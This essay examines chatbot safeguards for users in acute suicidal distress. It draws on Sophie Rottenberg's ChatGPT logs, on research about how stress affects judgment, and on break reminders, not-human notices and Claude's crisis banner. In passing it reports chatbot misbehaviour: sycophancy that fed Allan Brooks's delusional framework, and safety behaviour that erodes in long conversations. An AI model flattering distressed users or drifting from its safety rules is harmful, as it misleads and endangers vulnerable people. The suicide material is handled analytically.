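# Chatbot safeguards that do not rely on a distressed user's own judgment

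## Why it matters who has to notice the problem

Chatbot safeguards are measures that companies build into conversational AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to keep users from coming to harm. Many give the user information, such as a reminder to take a break, a disclaimer that the program is not a therapist, or a banner with a helpline number. These are user-dependent safeguards, which work only if the user notices a problem, judges it correctly and acts at that moment. Acute distress, a short period of overwhelming emotion that includes suicidal crises, can weaken the user's ability to do these things. Other safeguards do not depend on the user's judgment in the moment. A company can look for signs of danger itself, change how the chatbot replies, withhold information, carry out a choice the user made earlier while calm, or bring in another person.

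Nearly everything depended on the user in the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in early February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reconstructs her last months from a chat log of nearly 1,800 pages and interviews with her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley. Rottenberg had left a job as a public health policy analyst in 2024. That fall she complained of anxiety and poor sleep, by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression, and she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, found her a local therapist, and her parents put her in touch with doctors. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal.

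Rottenberg had told ChatGPT that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her healing. She mostly used it for things like recipes and cover letters, but she had also used a prompt that circulated on Reddit to make it act as a therapist named Harry. ChatGPT called her brave and gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a professional, writing down triggers and coping strategies, and calling 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The advice was sensible enough, but every step was something she had to do herself. Reiley says her daughter could not act on much of it and suspects that the long bulleted format made it easy to ignore. It is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted 988.

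One case, told largely by a grieving parent, cannot show that a different safeguard would have saved Rottenberg. In the broadcast version of the story, *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, Chatterjee (2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death, but thinks that without a chatbot to confide in, her daughter would probably have let more slip to the people around her and might be alive. That is a guess, and Rottenberg might equally have told no one. The log is also old for this technology, and the experts Chatterjee interviewed think chatbots have become much safer since. It is stronger evidence that, after Rottenberg disclosed, the product left it to her to decide what to do next.

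### Four steps, all of them the user's

A user-dependent safeguard requires a person to notice that something is wrong, judge how serious it is, choose a response, and carry it out.

Rottenberg managed the first, since she named the suicidal thoughts herself. Whether she managed the second is less clear. Reiley points out that the chatbot never did a risk assessment, the set of questions a clinician uses to gauge how likely an attempt is, so any judgment of the danger was left to her daughter. For the third, Rottenberg had six steps to choose from, most with their own options. The fourth meant making a phone call or telling her therapist what she had been keeping back. Reiley thinks shame stopped her daughter. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, read the log for NPR and faulted the chatbot for not exploring why Rottenberg would not confide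 in anyone.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole process can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has an 80% chance of getting each of the four steps right once the earlier ones have gone well. The chance of getting through all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Making the helpline number larger or the wording kinder may improve one step but leave the others unchanged.

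Safety tests can rest on the same assumption. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, warn that the usual benchmarks may be designed for users who recognize that they are in crisis, want clinical help and can act on a referral. They surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason they gave for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others. A phone number helps someone who does not know where to turn, but it does much less for someone who knows and feels unable to impose, which seems closer to Rottenberg's position.

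In the same survey, participants' preference for crisis escalation declined as the severity of their condition rose. Escalation here means any step up in response to risk, from asking a direct question to alerting another person or emergency services. The participants had already chosen to confide in a chatbot, and their stated preferences do not establish what would help them in a crisis. But if the pattern holds more widely, a safeguard that waits for the user to ask for escalation will tend to miss the users in most danger.

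### Who judges, and when

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to give the kinds of reply they want. Besides the model, the product includes standing instructions that the company writes and the model receives before each conversation, and the company can also run separate software during the conversation.

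One such piece of software is a classifier, a model that sorts messages or conversations, in this case by signs of risk. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs one on Claude.ai. It scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When it flags something, a banner appears that offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call, or resources for the user's country.

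That banner is hard to label as a whole because the company notices the problem, but the user still has to choose and act. It is more useful to ask who makes the judgment at each step, and when.

| Who judges | When | Examples | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | During the crisis | Break reminder, disclaimer, list of helplines | The user gets through all four steps while distressed |
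| The user | Earlier, while calm | A contact named in advance, a written safety plan | The user set it up, and something puts it into effect later |
| The provider | During the conversation | Classifier, more cautious replies, review by staff | The company detects the danger and responds well |
| Another person | After an alert or a handover | Parent, friend, crisis counselor | The message arrives, and the person knows what to do |
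| Nobody, at the time | Before any conversation, as a default | Information withheld from everyone, limits that apply unless changed | The default suits most of the people it covers |

The third row describes provider-side safeguards, which the company triggers and carries out without the user asking. Many products fit more than one row. One example is Trusted Contact, an option OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2026. The user names someone in advance, and software and then staff look for danger. If they find it, the named person gets a message.

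A safeguard that doesn't rely on the user's judgment can still fail in other ways. For example, parents cannot respond to an alert they never receive. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. OpenAI disputes the test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters, a company spokesperson said alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, so most of the testing may have ended too early. Either way, a parent who had just linked an account could have believed that alerts were already working.

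Defaults are appealing because they come closest to needing no judgment in the moment, but someone had to choose them earlier, often for people they had never met. OpenAI applies stronger protections by default to users under 18, covering self-harm and eating disorders among other subjects, and lets parents set quiet hours on linked accounts. 凤凰网 reports that the teen version switches on when users give an age under 18 or when the system estimates that they may be minors. A 17-year-old whom the system takes for an adult gets the adult defaults. A 29-year-old in Rottenberg's condition would also get them, which would be correct for her age, but her age was not what put her at risk.

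### A crisis is not a habit

Emotional reliance on a chatbot usually builds over weeks or months, whereas a suicidal crisis can become acute within hours. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the worrying form of reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, probably contributes a good deal to this reliance, since agreeable replies give people a reason to come back.

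Gradual trouble can begin with ordinary use. NPR (2026) describes Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who for a couple of years had asked ChatGPT about things like weight loss and whether a shepherd's pie would kill his dog. In May 2025 he asked it a question about pi. This led to a long discussion of mathematics and reality, and before long ChatGPT was telling him that he was creating a new framework. A history like this may contain no single message that looks like an emergency.

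Safeguards that depend on the user's judgment have many chances to work when a problem develops slowly. Someone who ignores a break reminder on Monday may heed one on Thursday, and a friend may remark on the habit in between. In a suicidal crisis, the first failure may be fatal, which is a reason for protection that does not need the user's cooperation. But such protection can be too drastic for a slower problem, and few people would want a company to call emergency services because a lonely user had grown fond of a chatbot.

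Some recent measures cover only acute problems. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, called safety summaries, that carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one for a limited time. A request that looks harmless alone may look different beside what the same person wrote last week, so the summaries can help detect a crisis that develops slowly. But OpenAI restricted this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it does not address attachment itself.

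The distinction applies to problems more than to people, because the same person can have a slow problem for a long time and an acute one on a particular night. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of conversations in which users' delusions grew over time, includes 69 messages in which participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Rottenberg's log likewise ran for months before she died. A company that tracks only hours of use, or only alarming sentences, will miss one of the two kinds of problem.

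### How many people this concerns

The best-known figures come from the October 2025 post in which OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of trouble appear in ChatGPT's traffic. The last column below multiplies those shares by the more than 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 900 million users |
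|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.35 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

One person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. The head counts also combine a rate from one date with the number of users on another.

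To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to each kind of sensitive conversation, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and then searched real traffic for matches. The company acknowledges that because these events are so rare, small changes in measurement can greatly change the result, and that a search broad enough to find most real cases also picks up false ones. If the search wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those false alarms would equal two-thirds of the reported suicide figure. OpenAI published no error rate with the estimates, but it warned that they may change materially and that later measurements may not be comparable.

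An undercount is at least as likely as an overcount. The 0.15% includes only explicit indicators, so it leaves out people who hint, ask a practical question without giving the reason, or say nothing. A weekly share also does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could be close to the weekly one if the same users are counted each week, or many times larger if they are mostly different people.

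Newer figures are scarce. NPR in August 2026 and Varadarajan and colleagues in November 2026 both still relied on the 0.15%. OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026, found that they spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to 凤凰网, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. These figures measure heavy use and are hardly relevant to crisis. Rottenberg's parents saw her every day and had no idea how long she spent chatting, but the content of the chats is what should have worried them.

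None of the estimates shows what happened to anyone afterward, or whether the chatbot made things better or worse. Records of actual harm do describe outcomes, but they don't show how many conversations lie behind them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies recorded incidents in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and lists two for 2024, both suicides, and twelve for 2025. Of those twelve, six concern individual people, three are reports of safety tests, and three are composite accounts, one of which rests on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The individual cases mostly came to light through physical harm or a lawsuit, so a conversation that ended with someone safely calling a friend would not appear.

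## What acute distress does to judgment

Most of the evidence on stress and judgment comes from experiments with healthy volunteers, who hold a hand in ice water or give a speech to an unfriendly panel and then take a test. Fewer studies cover people who have been suicidal. On average, stress makes careful thinking slightly worse, though several experiments found no effect and at least one found an improvement.

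### Two kinds of thinking

Psychologists often explain the effects of stress with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two modes. Intuitive processing is fast and automatic, while deliberate processing is slow and takes effort but lets a person catch intuitive mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost €1.10 and the pair €1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, and people who get it wrong usually haven't stopped to check.

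In *Stress potentiates decision biases*, Yu (2016) proposed that stress switches people from deliberation to intuition. Yu based this model on a review of behavioral and brain-imaging studies, in which stressed people acted more from habit, relied more on gut feelings in social situations and were less likely to adjust a first judgment. If the model is right, someone who has already decided that a helpline is useless will probably not reconsider when a chatbot shows the number again. Yu offered the model as a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

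*Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* describes the two hormone systems that begin the proposed biological route. One releases catecholamines such as noradrenaline, which stops acting within minutes, and the other releases cortisol, which affects the brain for longer. Yu predicts that activity then falls in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control, and rises in deeper regions involved in emotional reactions. Vogel, Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Adaptation under Stress*, attribute part of the change to one of the brain's receptors for cortisol and similar hormones. They say this receptor triggers a rapid shift away from systems based in the hippocampus, and probably the prefrontal cortex, toward less demanding habit systems.

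Brain scans give this account some support. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people did about five minutes of stressful mental arithmetic and then made choices involving risk. Parts of the prefrontal cortex became more active during the arithmetic but did not stay that way during the choices, which the researchers take as evidence for Yu's model. But a change in brain activity does not show directly that someone deliberated less. The stressed participants also chose the safe option more often, which most people would not call poor judgment.

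Some psychologists doubt that there are two modes at all. In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that the features supposed to define each mode, such as awareness, intention, effort and control, do not reliably occur together. A driver who brakes for a child acts fast and with little effort, but also on purpose. If these critics are right, stress could impair one of these features without affecting the others.

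Intuition is not always wrong. Psychologists use the bat-and-ball puzzle because the intuitive answer is incorrect, but a frightened person who calls a sister on impulse is also acting on intuition. To design a safeguard, developers need to know which abilities stress weakens, and by how much.

### Planning, reflection and memory

Otto and colleagues, in *Working-memory capacity protects model-based learning from stress* (2013), studied planning with a two-step choice task. In each round, participants first picked one of two options. Each option usually led to its own second screen but occasionally led to the other's, where a further choice could win money. Sometimes a participant would pick option A, land on the screen that usually follows B, and win. Someone who simply repeats whatever won money will then pick A again, while someone who plans will pick B, because B is more likely to lead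 back to that screen. Over many rounds, such choices show how much a participant is planning.

In Otto's study, stress from cold water made people rely less on planning when choosing, especially people with low working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and work with it. Planning on this kind of task depends on working memory even without stress, and *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports a correlation of about 0.41 between them. Stress may use up this limited resource, which would run out sooner in people who start with less of it. That would explain Otto's result without a switch from one mode of thinking to another.

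A related experiment suggests that setbacks matter as well. In *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*, 52 people completed a two-stage learning task, half of them after a stressful hand immersion. The stressed group earned less and picked the better first option less often, but their learning became more habit-like only after choices that had gone badly. People in crisis have often had many setbacks, although missing a small payment in a laboratory is a very weak stand-in for them.

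*Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking* (Margittai, Nave and colleagues, 2016) tested which hormone was responsible. The study randomly assigned 83 healthy men to receive a placebo, a cortisol tablet, a drug that raises noradrenaline, or both drugs. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had received what. After 45 minutes, the men took the cognitive reflection test, which consists of the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones.

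Men who had taken cortisol scored lower (p = .025), while the noradrenaline drug had no effect, either alone or with cortisol. Cortisol accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores. The extra mistakes were mostly the tempting answers, such as 10 cents, and other wrong answers did not become more common. This makes it less likely that cortisol had simply made the men careless or bad at arithmetic.

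How stressed the men felt was a poor guide to how well they reasoned. The noradrenaline drug made them feel more stressed but did not lower their scores, whereas cortisol lowered their scores without making them feel more stressed. This suggests that people can reason worse without noticing, which is a problem for safeguards that rely on the user's judgment. Margittai and colleagues caution, though, that a tablet can raise cortisol above natural levels and does not produce the emotions that come with a real threat. They also tested no women.

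Single experiments of this size can easily mislead, so the pooled results are more useful. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the mental abilities behind planning and goal-directed action. The meta-analysis covers three of them: working memory, cognitive flexibility (switching between rules or ways of thinking), and inhibition (holding back a response or ignoring a distraction).

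Working memory had the most data, with 34 studies and 1,353 participants. Stress lowered performance by 0.197 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.330). If scores follow a bell curve, the average stressed person scores at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group, a loss most people would not notice in a friend.

The size of the loss depended on how much people had to keep in mind. On tasks that pushed working memory to its limit, such as judging whether each letter matches the one heard three letters earlier, the loss was 0.303 standard deviations, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 38th. On easier tasks it was 0.049, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is probably the most useful finding in the literature for designing safeguards, because a company can control how much users have to remember even though it cannot control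 how stressed they are.

Stress also impaired cognitive flexibility, but only six studies, with 280 participants, had tested it. If the finding holds, it matters in suicidal crises, when a person may need to shift from a fixed idea to another way of seeing the situation.

### The dispute over inhibition

The results for inhibition have been disputed. Shields and colleagues reported that stress made people worse at ignoring distractions (cognitive inhibition) but better at stopping an action they were about to take (response inhibition). If true, this would be mildly reassuring, because a person in distress could still stop at the last moment.

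Dang (2017), in a commentary also titled *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that the result depended on how the meta-analysis had sorted its tasks. In four studies, for example, participants had to press a key for most items but hold back for a rare one. Shields and colleagues had counted this as ignoring distractions, but Dang thought it obviously measured stopping. When Dang reclassified those four studies as measuring stopping, the benefit of stress for stopping shrank to 0.06 standard deviations and was no longer significant. Dang also argued that several other tasks, such as repeating a list of numbers, did not measure inhibition at all. Excluding them left four studies of cognitive inhibition, which were too few and too mixed to support a conclusion.

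Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original sorting. Earlier research had linked mistakes on the disputed task to lapses of attention rather than failures to stop. The effect of stress on the task (−0.290) was also close to its effect on other attention tasks (−0.182) and far from its effect on stopping tasks (0.295). The first argument is better. The second is somewhat circular because it uses the effect of stress to group the tasks, then uses those groups to measure the effect of stress.

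Shields nevertheless agreed with Dang that the question was still open. After a separate critique by Roos and colleagues, Shields and Yonelinas also acknowledged, in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses* (2018), that a meta-analysis of such varied outcomes has limits. Designers therefore shouldn't assume either that distressed users can stop themselves or that they can't. The findings on working memory do not depend on this dispute.

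### When stress helps or does nothing

Some of the same researchers also found one of the strongest results in the other direction. In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) had 61 students describe their qualifications for a job they wanted and then do difficult math, all on camera and in front of stern evaluators. Another 58 students read a scientific article aloud and did math with nobody judging them. About 15 minutes later, everyone took a test of decision-making competence. The test measures, among other things, whether people answer consistently when a question emphasizes an option's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether they know the limits of their own knowledge.

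The stressed students did better, averaging about 106 on a scale that put the unstressed average at 100 (p = .038). The test has some connection to ordinary life, since people who score low are more likely to have had bad outcomes such as a night in jail.

However, the stressed group's scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 22 compared with 15. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, roughly one student in six would score below 85 in either group. So the higher average does not mean that fewer people did very badly, and a safeguard mainly has to work for the people who do.

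A competence test also measures whether people can recognize a good decision, which is different from making one. Shields and colleagues speculate that stress makes rewards more tempting and bad feelings more intense, so people may act against their better judgment even when it is intact. This would fit Rottenberg's case, since she apparently knew what professional help was but still could not bring herself to tell her therapist.

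Other experiments found no effect. In *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015) threatened participants with unpredictable electric shocks. The participants felt stressed, but this did not change how much wording swayed their choices (83 people) or how they weighed earlier against later rewards (36 people). *No Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice* tested whether stressed people prefer smaller, sooner payments, as the researchers expected, and found no evidence that they do. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* even found that stress briefly helped people switch between tasks, which conflicts with the meta-analysis.

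Part of the disagreement may come from the choices that participants faced. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarizes a separate meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty, in which stress had a significant effect only where chasing rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy. *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* tested people two hours after a stressful experience and found them more cautious about possible gains, but only when the safe option and the gamble were worth the same on average. When one was worth more, people still chose it.

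The effects of stress also differ between people, but not in ways that a company could use. *Acute stress impairs cognitive flexibility in men, not women* (Shields, Trainor and colleagues, 2016) reports the sex difference in its title. The meta-analysis also found more damage to working memory in men, although its hypothesis was the reverse, based on two earlier experiments in which stress impaired women and tended to help men. In the experiment on decision-making competence, sex made no detectable difference. Within the meta-analysis, the true effect on working memory appears to vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.33, which is larger than the average effect.

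### People who have been suicidal

Nearly all of these volunteers were healthy, and the meta-analysis excluded studies of people with a known psychiatric disorder. *Cognitive Control in Suicide Ideators and Suicide Attempters* (Brokke, Landrø and Haaland, 2020) instead tested acute psychiatric patients in southern Norway whose doctors had referred them because of suicide risk. It compared 31 patients who had thought about suicide but never attempted it with 61 who had attempted it.

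One test asked patients to name the color of the ink in which a word appeared while ignoring the word, which spelled a different color. Those who had attempted suicide averaged 8.5 and the others 9.9, where higher is better. This suggests weaker control of attention, but the result was borderline (p = .05) and the researchers did not correct for comparing many measures. The groups scored about the same on a harder version that also required switching between rules. When the analysis considered several measures together, better switching was associated with having made an attempt.

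The patients also completed a 75-item questionnaire about problems with self-control and planning in daily life, and the two groups gave similar answers. Brokke and colleagues suggest that patients may be unaware of their weaknesses in cognitive control. Margittai's volunteers showed a similar gap between how they felt and how they reasoned. Neither study tested awareness directly, but both give a reason to doubt safeguards that rely on people to notice when their thinking has changed.

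The Norwegian result is consistent with an earlier meta-analysis of 25 studies and 2,323 people, which Brokke and colleagues describe. People who had attempted suicide did worse than other patients and healthy people on the ink-color test, a gambling task and a test of verbal fluency. However, these studies compare different people rather than the same person on good and bad days. The weakness might be a lasting trait, a result of the attempt or of the illness behind it, or something that appears mainly in a crisis.

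An experiment can separate these possibilities by stressing people who are already at risk and testing them before and after. Sohn, Bray and colleagues did this in *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth* (2026) with 40 people aged 16 to 24 who had each attempted suicide at least twice. Cyberball is a computer game in which the participant seems to play catch with two other people, though the computer controls both. Half the group got three early throws and then none, while the other half got 13 of the 30 throws, more than a fair share. Being left out is a mild version of the interpersonal stress that often precedes a suicidal crisis in young people.

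The excluded group felt far less belonging and control after the game, so they had evidently noticed the exclusion. But their performance did not change measurably more than the other group's on three tests of risky decision-making, the ink-color test or a test of how strongly people associate themselves with death. The groups did differ in sadness, anger and loneliness, mainly because the people who got extra throws felt better afterward.

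This is evidence against the idea that any rejection makes a vulnerable person's judgment collapse, but it isn't strong. With 40 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The game lasted about two minutes, and for safety the researchers excluded anyone who currently intended suicide or had made an attempt in the past month. Sohn and colleagues also point out that their participants may have been doing so poorly at the start that they had little room to get worse. Most people who die by suicide die on their first attempt, so people who have survived several may not be typical.

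### Ten minutes or three hours

The time available to help depends on how fast a crisis moves. In *The duration of the suicidal process*, Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) asked 82 patients at an Austrian psychiatric hospital, within three days of a suicide attempt, how long it had been from their first current thought of suicide to the attempt. Thirty-nine of them (47.6%) reported ten minutes or less. Because the sample was small, the true share among similar patients could plausibly be from about 37% to 58%.

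In a later study, many people reported less than five minutes and many others more than three hours, so an average would describe almost nobody. Some people may have time to read, talk and change their minds, but others may have time for only a few taps.

Deisenhammer and colleagues found no association between patients' scores on an impulsiveness scale and how long the suicidal process lasted, so a company could not identify users who would act quickly by looking for impulsive ones. Most of the 82 patients were alone during the process, but 63 reported some kind of contact with another person.

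The ten-minute figure warrants caution. Patients were recalling a crisis, when few people keep track of time. Some may have described the attempt as sudden because that felt less shameful, or because they hoped to go home sooner. The phrase "first current thought" also excludes earlier episodes. Rottenberg had disclosed suicidal thoughts well before her death, and someone with a similar history could truthfully report a final episode of ten minutes after months in which other people might have helped.

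The sample also includes only survivors. Patients whose process took longer showed a stronger intent to die, so slower cases may be more common among people who died. If so, the figure would overstate how often a fatal crisis lasts only minutes. But the danger also depends on the method, and a brief crisis can easily be fatal if a lethal method is at hand.

The timing also complicates the hormonal explanation. Margittai's volunteers took their test 45 minutes or more after swallowing cortisol, and the students in the decision-making experiment waited 15 minutes for their hormone levels to rise. A suicide attempt that follows the first thought by ten minutes would often be over before cortisol released at that moment had much effect, though the distress may have begun hours before the thought. Nobody in these studies measured hormones during a suicidal crisis, so applying Yu's model to one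 remains an analogy.

### From the laboratory to a crisis

Laboratory stress is necessarily mild. After facing the stern evaluators, the students rated their negative feelings at an average of 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. A suicidal crisis is presumably far more intense, and it often comes on top of depression, lack of sleep and months of strain. Shields and colleagues warn that the benefit they found is unlikely to extend to chronic stress. It is reasonable to expect a greater loss of judgment in a crisis than in these experiments, but no one has measured how much greater.

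The choices people make in these experiments also differ in kind from those in a crisis. An experimenter stresses people with cold water and then asks them about letters or money, which have nothing to do with the water. In a crisis, the decision is about the cause of the distress. The meta-analysis discusses one theory that stress diverts limited mental resources toward the immediate threat. This could help someone facing a fire, but it may harm someone whose threat is a feeling of being a burden, because attention to that feeling leaves less for reasons to doubt it.

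### What a designer can assume

The evidence supports designing safeguards for users who think somewhat worse than usual, but not for users who can't think at all. After a stressful experience, people still took the better gamble when one was clearly better, and some stressed students made better decisions than unstressed ones. Average test scores don't show whether an individual has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a specific choice at a specific time.

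Because people vary so much, a safeguard that suits the average distressed user may fail the ones who need it most. Sex and impulsiveness do not reliably identify these users, and asking users whether they are thinking clearly may not work either. It is safer to design for someone whose working memory is nearly full, even though the safeguard will seem too simple to others.

Even a small impairment adds up over several steps. If distress lowered the chance of completing each step in the earlier invented example from 80% to 75%, the chance of completing all four would fall from 41% to 32%. With only one step, it would fall from 80% to 75%. Removing steps helps more than making each one slightly easier.

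A long list of advice is poorly suited to someone in this state. To use Rottenberg's six-step plan, she had to keep several suggestions in mind, compare them and choose. Answering a single question with one word, or pressing one button to start a call, would have taken much less effort. No one in these experiments was using a chatbot, so this is an inference from the findings on working memory, though a fairly cautious one. A shorter message would do little harm even if the inference is wrong.

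The impairment also passes, but not on a predictable schedule. In the meta-analysis, working memory worsened as more time passed after the stress began, and people's choices about risk were still different two hours later. Once calm, the same person may be quite capable of weighing options and writing a safety plan. But a safeguard that needs an hour to take effect would have come too late for nearly half of Deisenhammer's patients, if they remembered the timing correctly.

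## Reminders, banners and ratings that leave the decision to the user

Chatbot companies commonly use four measures that leave much of the decision to the user: break reminders, reminders that the chatbot is not human, helpline banners, and ratings of the chatbot's replies. These measures differ in which steps they leave to the user among noticing, judging, choosing and acting.

| Measure | Notice | Judge | Choose | Act |
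|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Software notices a long session, but not distress | User | User | User stops chatting |
| Not-human reminder | User, who usually knows already | User | User, with no options to pick from | User |
| Helpline banner | Classifier | Mostly the user | User | User contacts a service |
| Rating | User | User | User | Company, later, for other users |

During a crisis, the most that software does in any of these is notice something. Rottenberg got that far without help.

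### Break reminders

In August 2025 ChatGPT began interrupting long sessions with a pop-up noting that the user has been chatting for a while and asking, "is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful." OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) presents the reminder as a way to keep users in control of their time. It gives no figures on whether the pop-up shortens sessions or makes anyone feel better.

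The pop-up is triggered by time spent chatting, which is a weak sign of acute distress. Someone who opens the app during a ten-minute crisis will never see it. If it appears three hours into a bad night, it only offers the user a break. To benefit, that person has to recognize the long session as a symptom, decide that stopping would help, and find something better to do, whereas pressing "Keep chatting" requires none of this. Stopping might not even be the right choice for a person who is alone and suicidal, because the pop-up doesn't connect them with anyone else.

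A break could still help because ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. A user who took a break and came back to a new conversation would avoid some of that risk, even if their judgment hadn't improved. But the pop-up doesn't suggest starting a new conversation, and a user who returns to the old one still has its long history.

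### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some lawmakers, including those in New York and California, want chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human, hoping that people will grow less attached to a program if they remember that it cannot feel anything. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper that disputes this. In it, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew they were talking to a program and became attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to increase closeness.

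*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) supports the claim that users already know. In its experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw no label. A second saw an "AI-generated" label in the European Union's design, on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

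The unlabeled chatbot moved opinions by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the labeled one by 13.1. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but 98% to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot, which is closer to the lawmakers' concern. The card that revealed the chatbot's purpose cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points.

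The participants discussed politics for only two to six turns, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for months might react differently. But the same explanation probably applies to both. A notice has little effect when it repeats what the reader already knows, and more when it adds something. It might help to tell a distressed user that chatbots tend to agree with people, although that is a guess from an experiment about something else.

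Even a user who takes the reminder seriously doesn't learn from it how much danger they are in or what to do about it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that it could do harm, because a lonely person may feel lonelier on hearing that their one source of support isn't a person. At the extreme, they warn, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message before dying by suicide. One message cannot show that reminders cause such wishes, and the two researchers call for studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them. They expect reminders to do less harm when the conversation is less emotional, which would make a crisis the worst time to show one.

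### Claude's banner, step by step

Claude's crisis banner relies less on the user's judgment. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a detection system separate from Claude triggers it, so the user does not have to ask for help or even describe the problem as a crisis. Anthropic would rather show the banner to people who don't need it than miss someone who does.

The user still has to do most of the judging. The banner can appear in response to a short story about suicide as well as a real disclosure, so seeing it does not tell people whether they are in danger. Anthropic advises users to dismiss it if it doesn't feel relevant. This is sensible for a novelist, but a person in crisis who thinks their problems are too small to bother anyone with may also find the banner irrelevant.

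The user then has a choice of local options from ThroughLine, which Anthropic says maintains a network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries. The user may also see a link to a safety plan tool from the nonprofit Koko. Anthropic recommends making such a plan when feeling steadier, so the link mainly gives someone in the middle of a crisis one more option to rule out.

Finally, the user has to contact the helpline and perhaps wait for a responder. Anthropic sends the helpline nothing from the conversation. This protects the user's privacy, and some people would probably never use the banner otherwise. But it also means the user has to explain everything again to a stranger, even after spending an hour finding the words the first time.

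After the banner appears, it does not reappear for about two hours. Suppose a user writes a dark scene for a novel at nine o'clock, sees the banner and closes it. At twenty to ten, the same user admits that the scene is about themselves. The banner would not reappear until about eleven. Many of the crises that Deisenhammer's patients recalled were several times shorter than that gap.

Claude itself may still suggest a helpline during those two hours, because Anthropic trains it to direct people toward human support. The pause is probably reasonable, since people stop reading a notice that appears after every message. A better rule might end the pause early when the signs of danger become stronger, as long as the classifier can detect the change.

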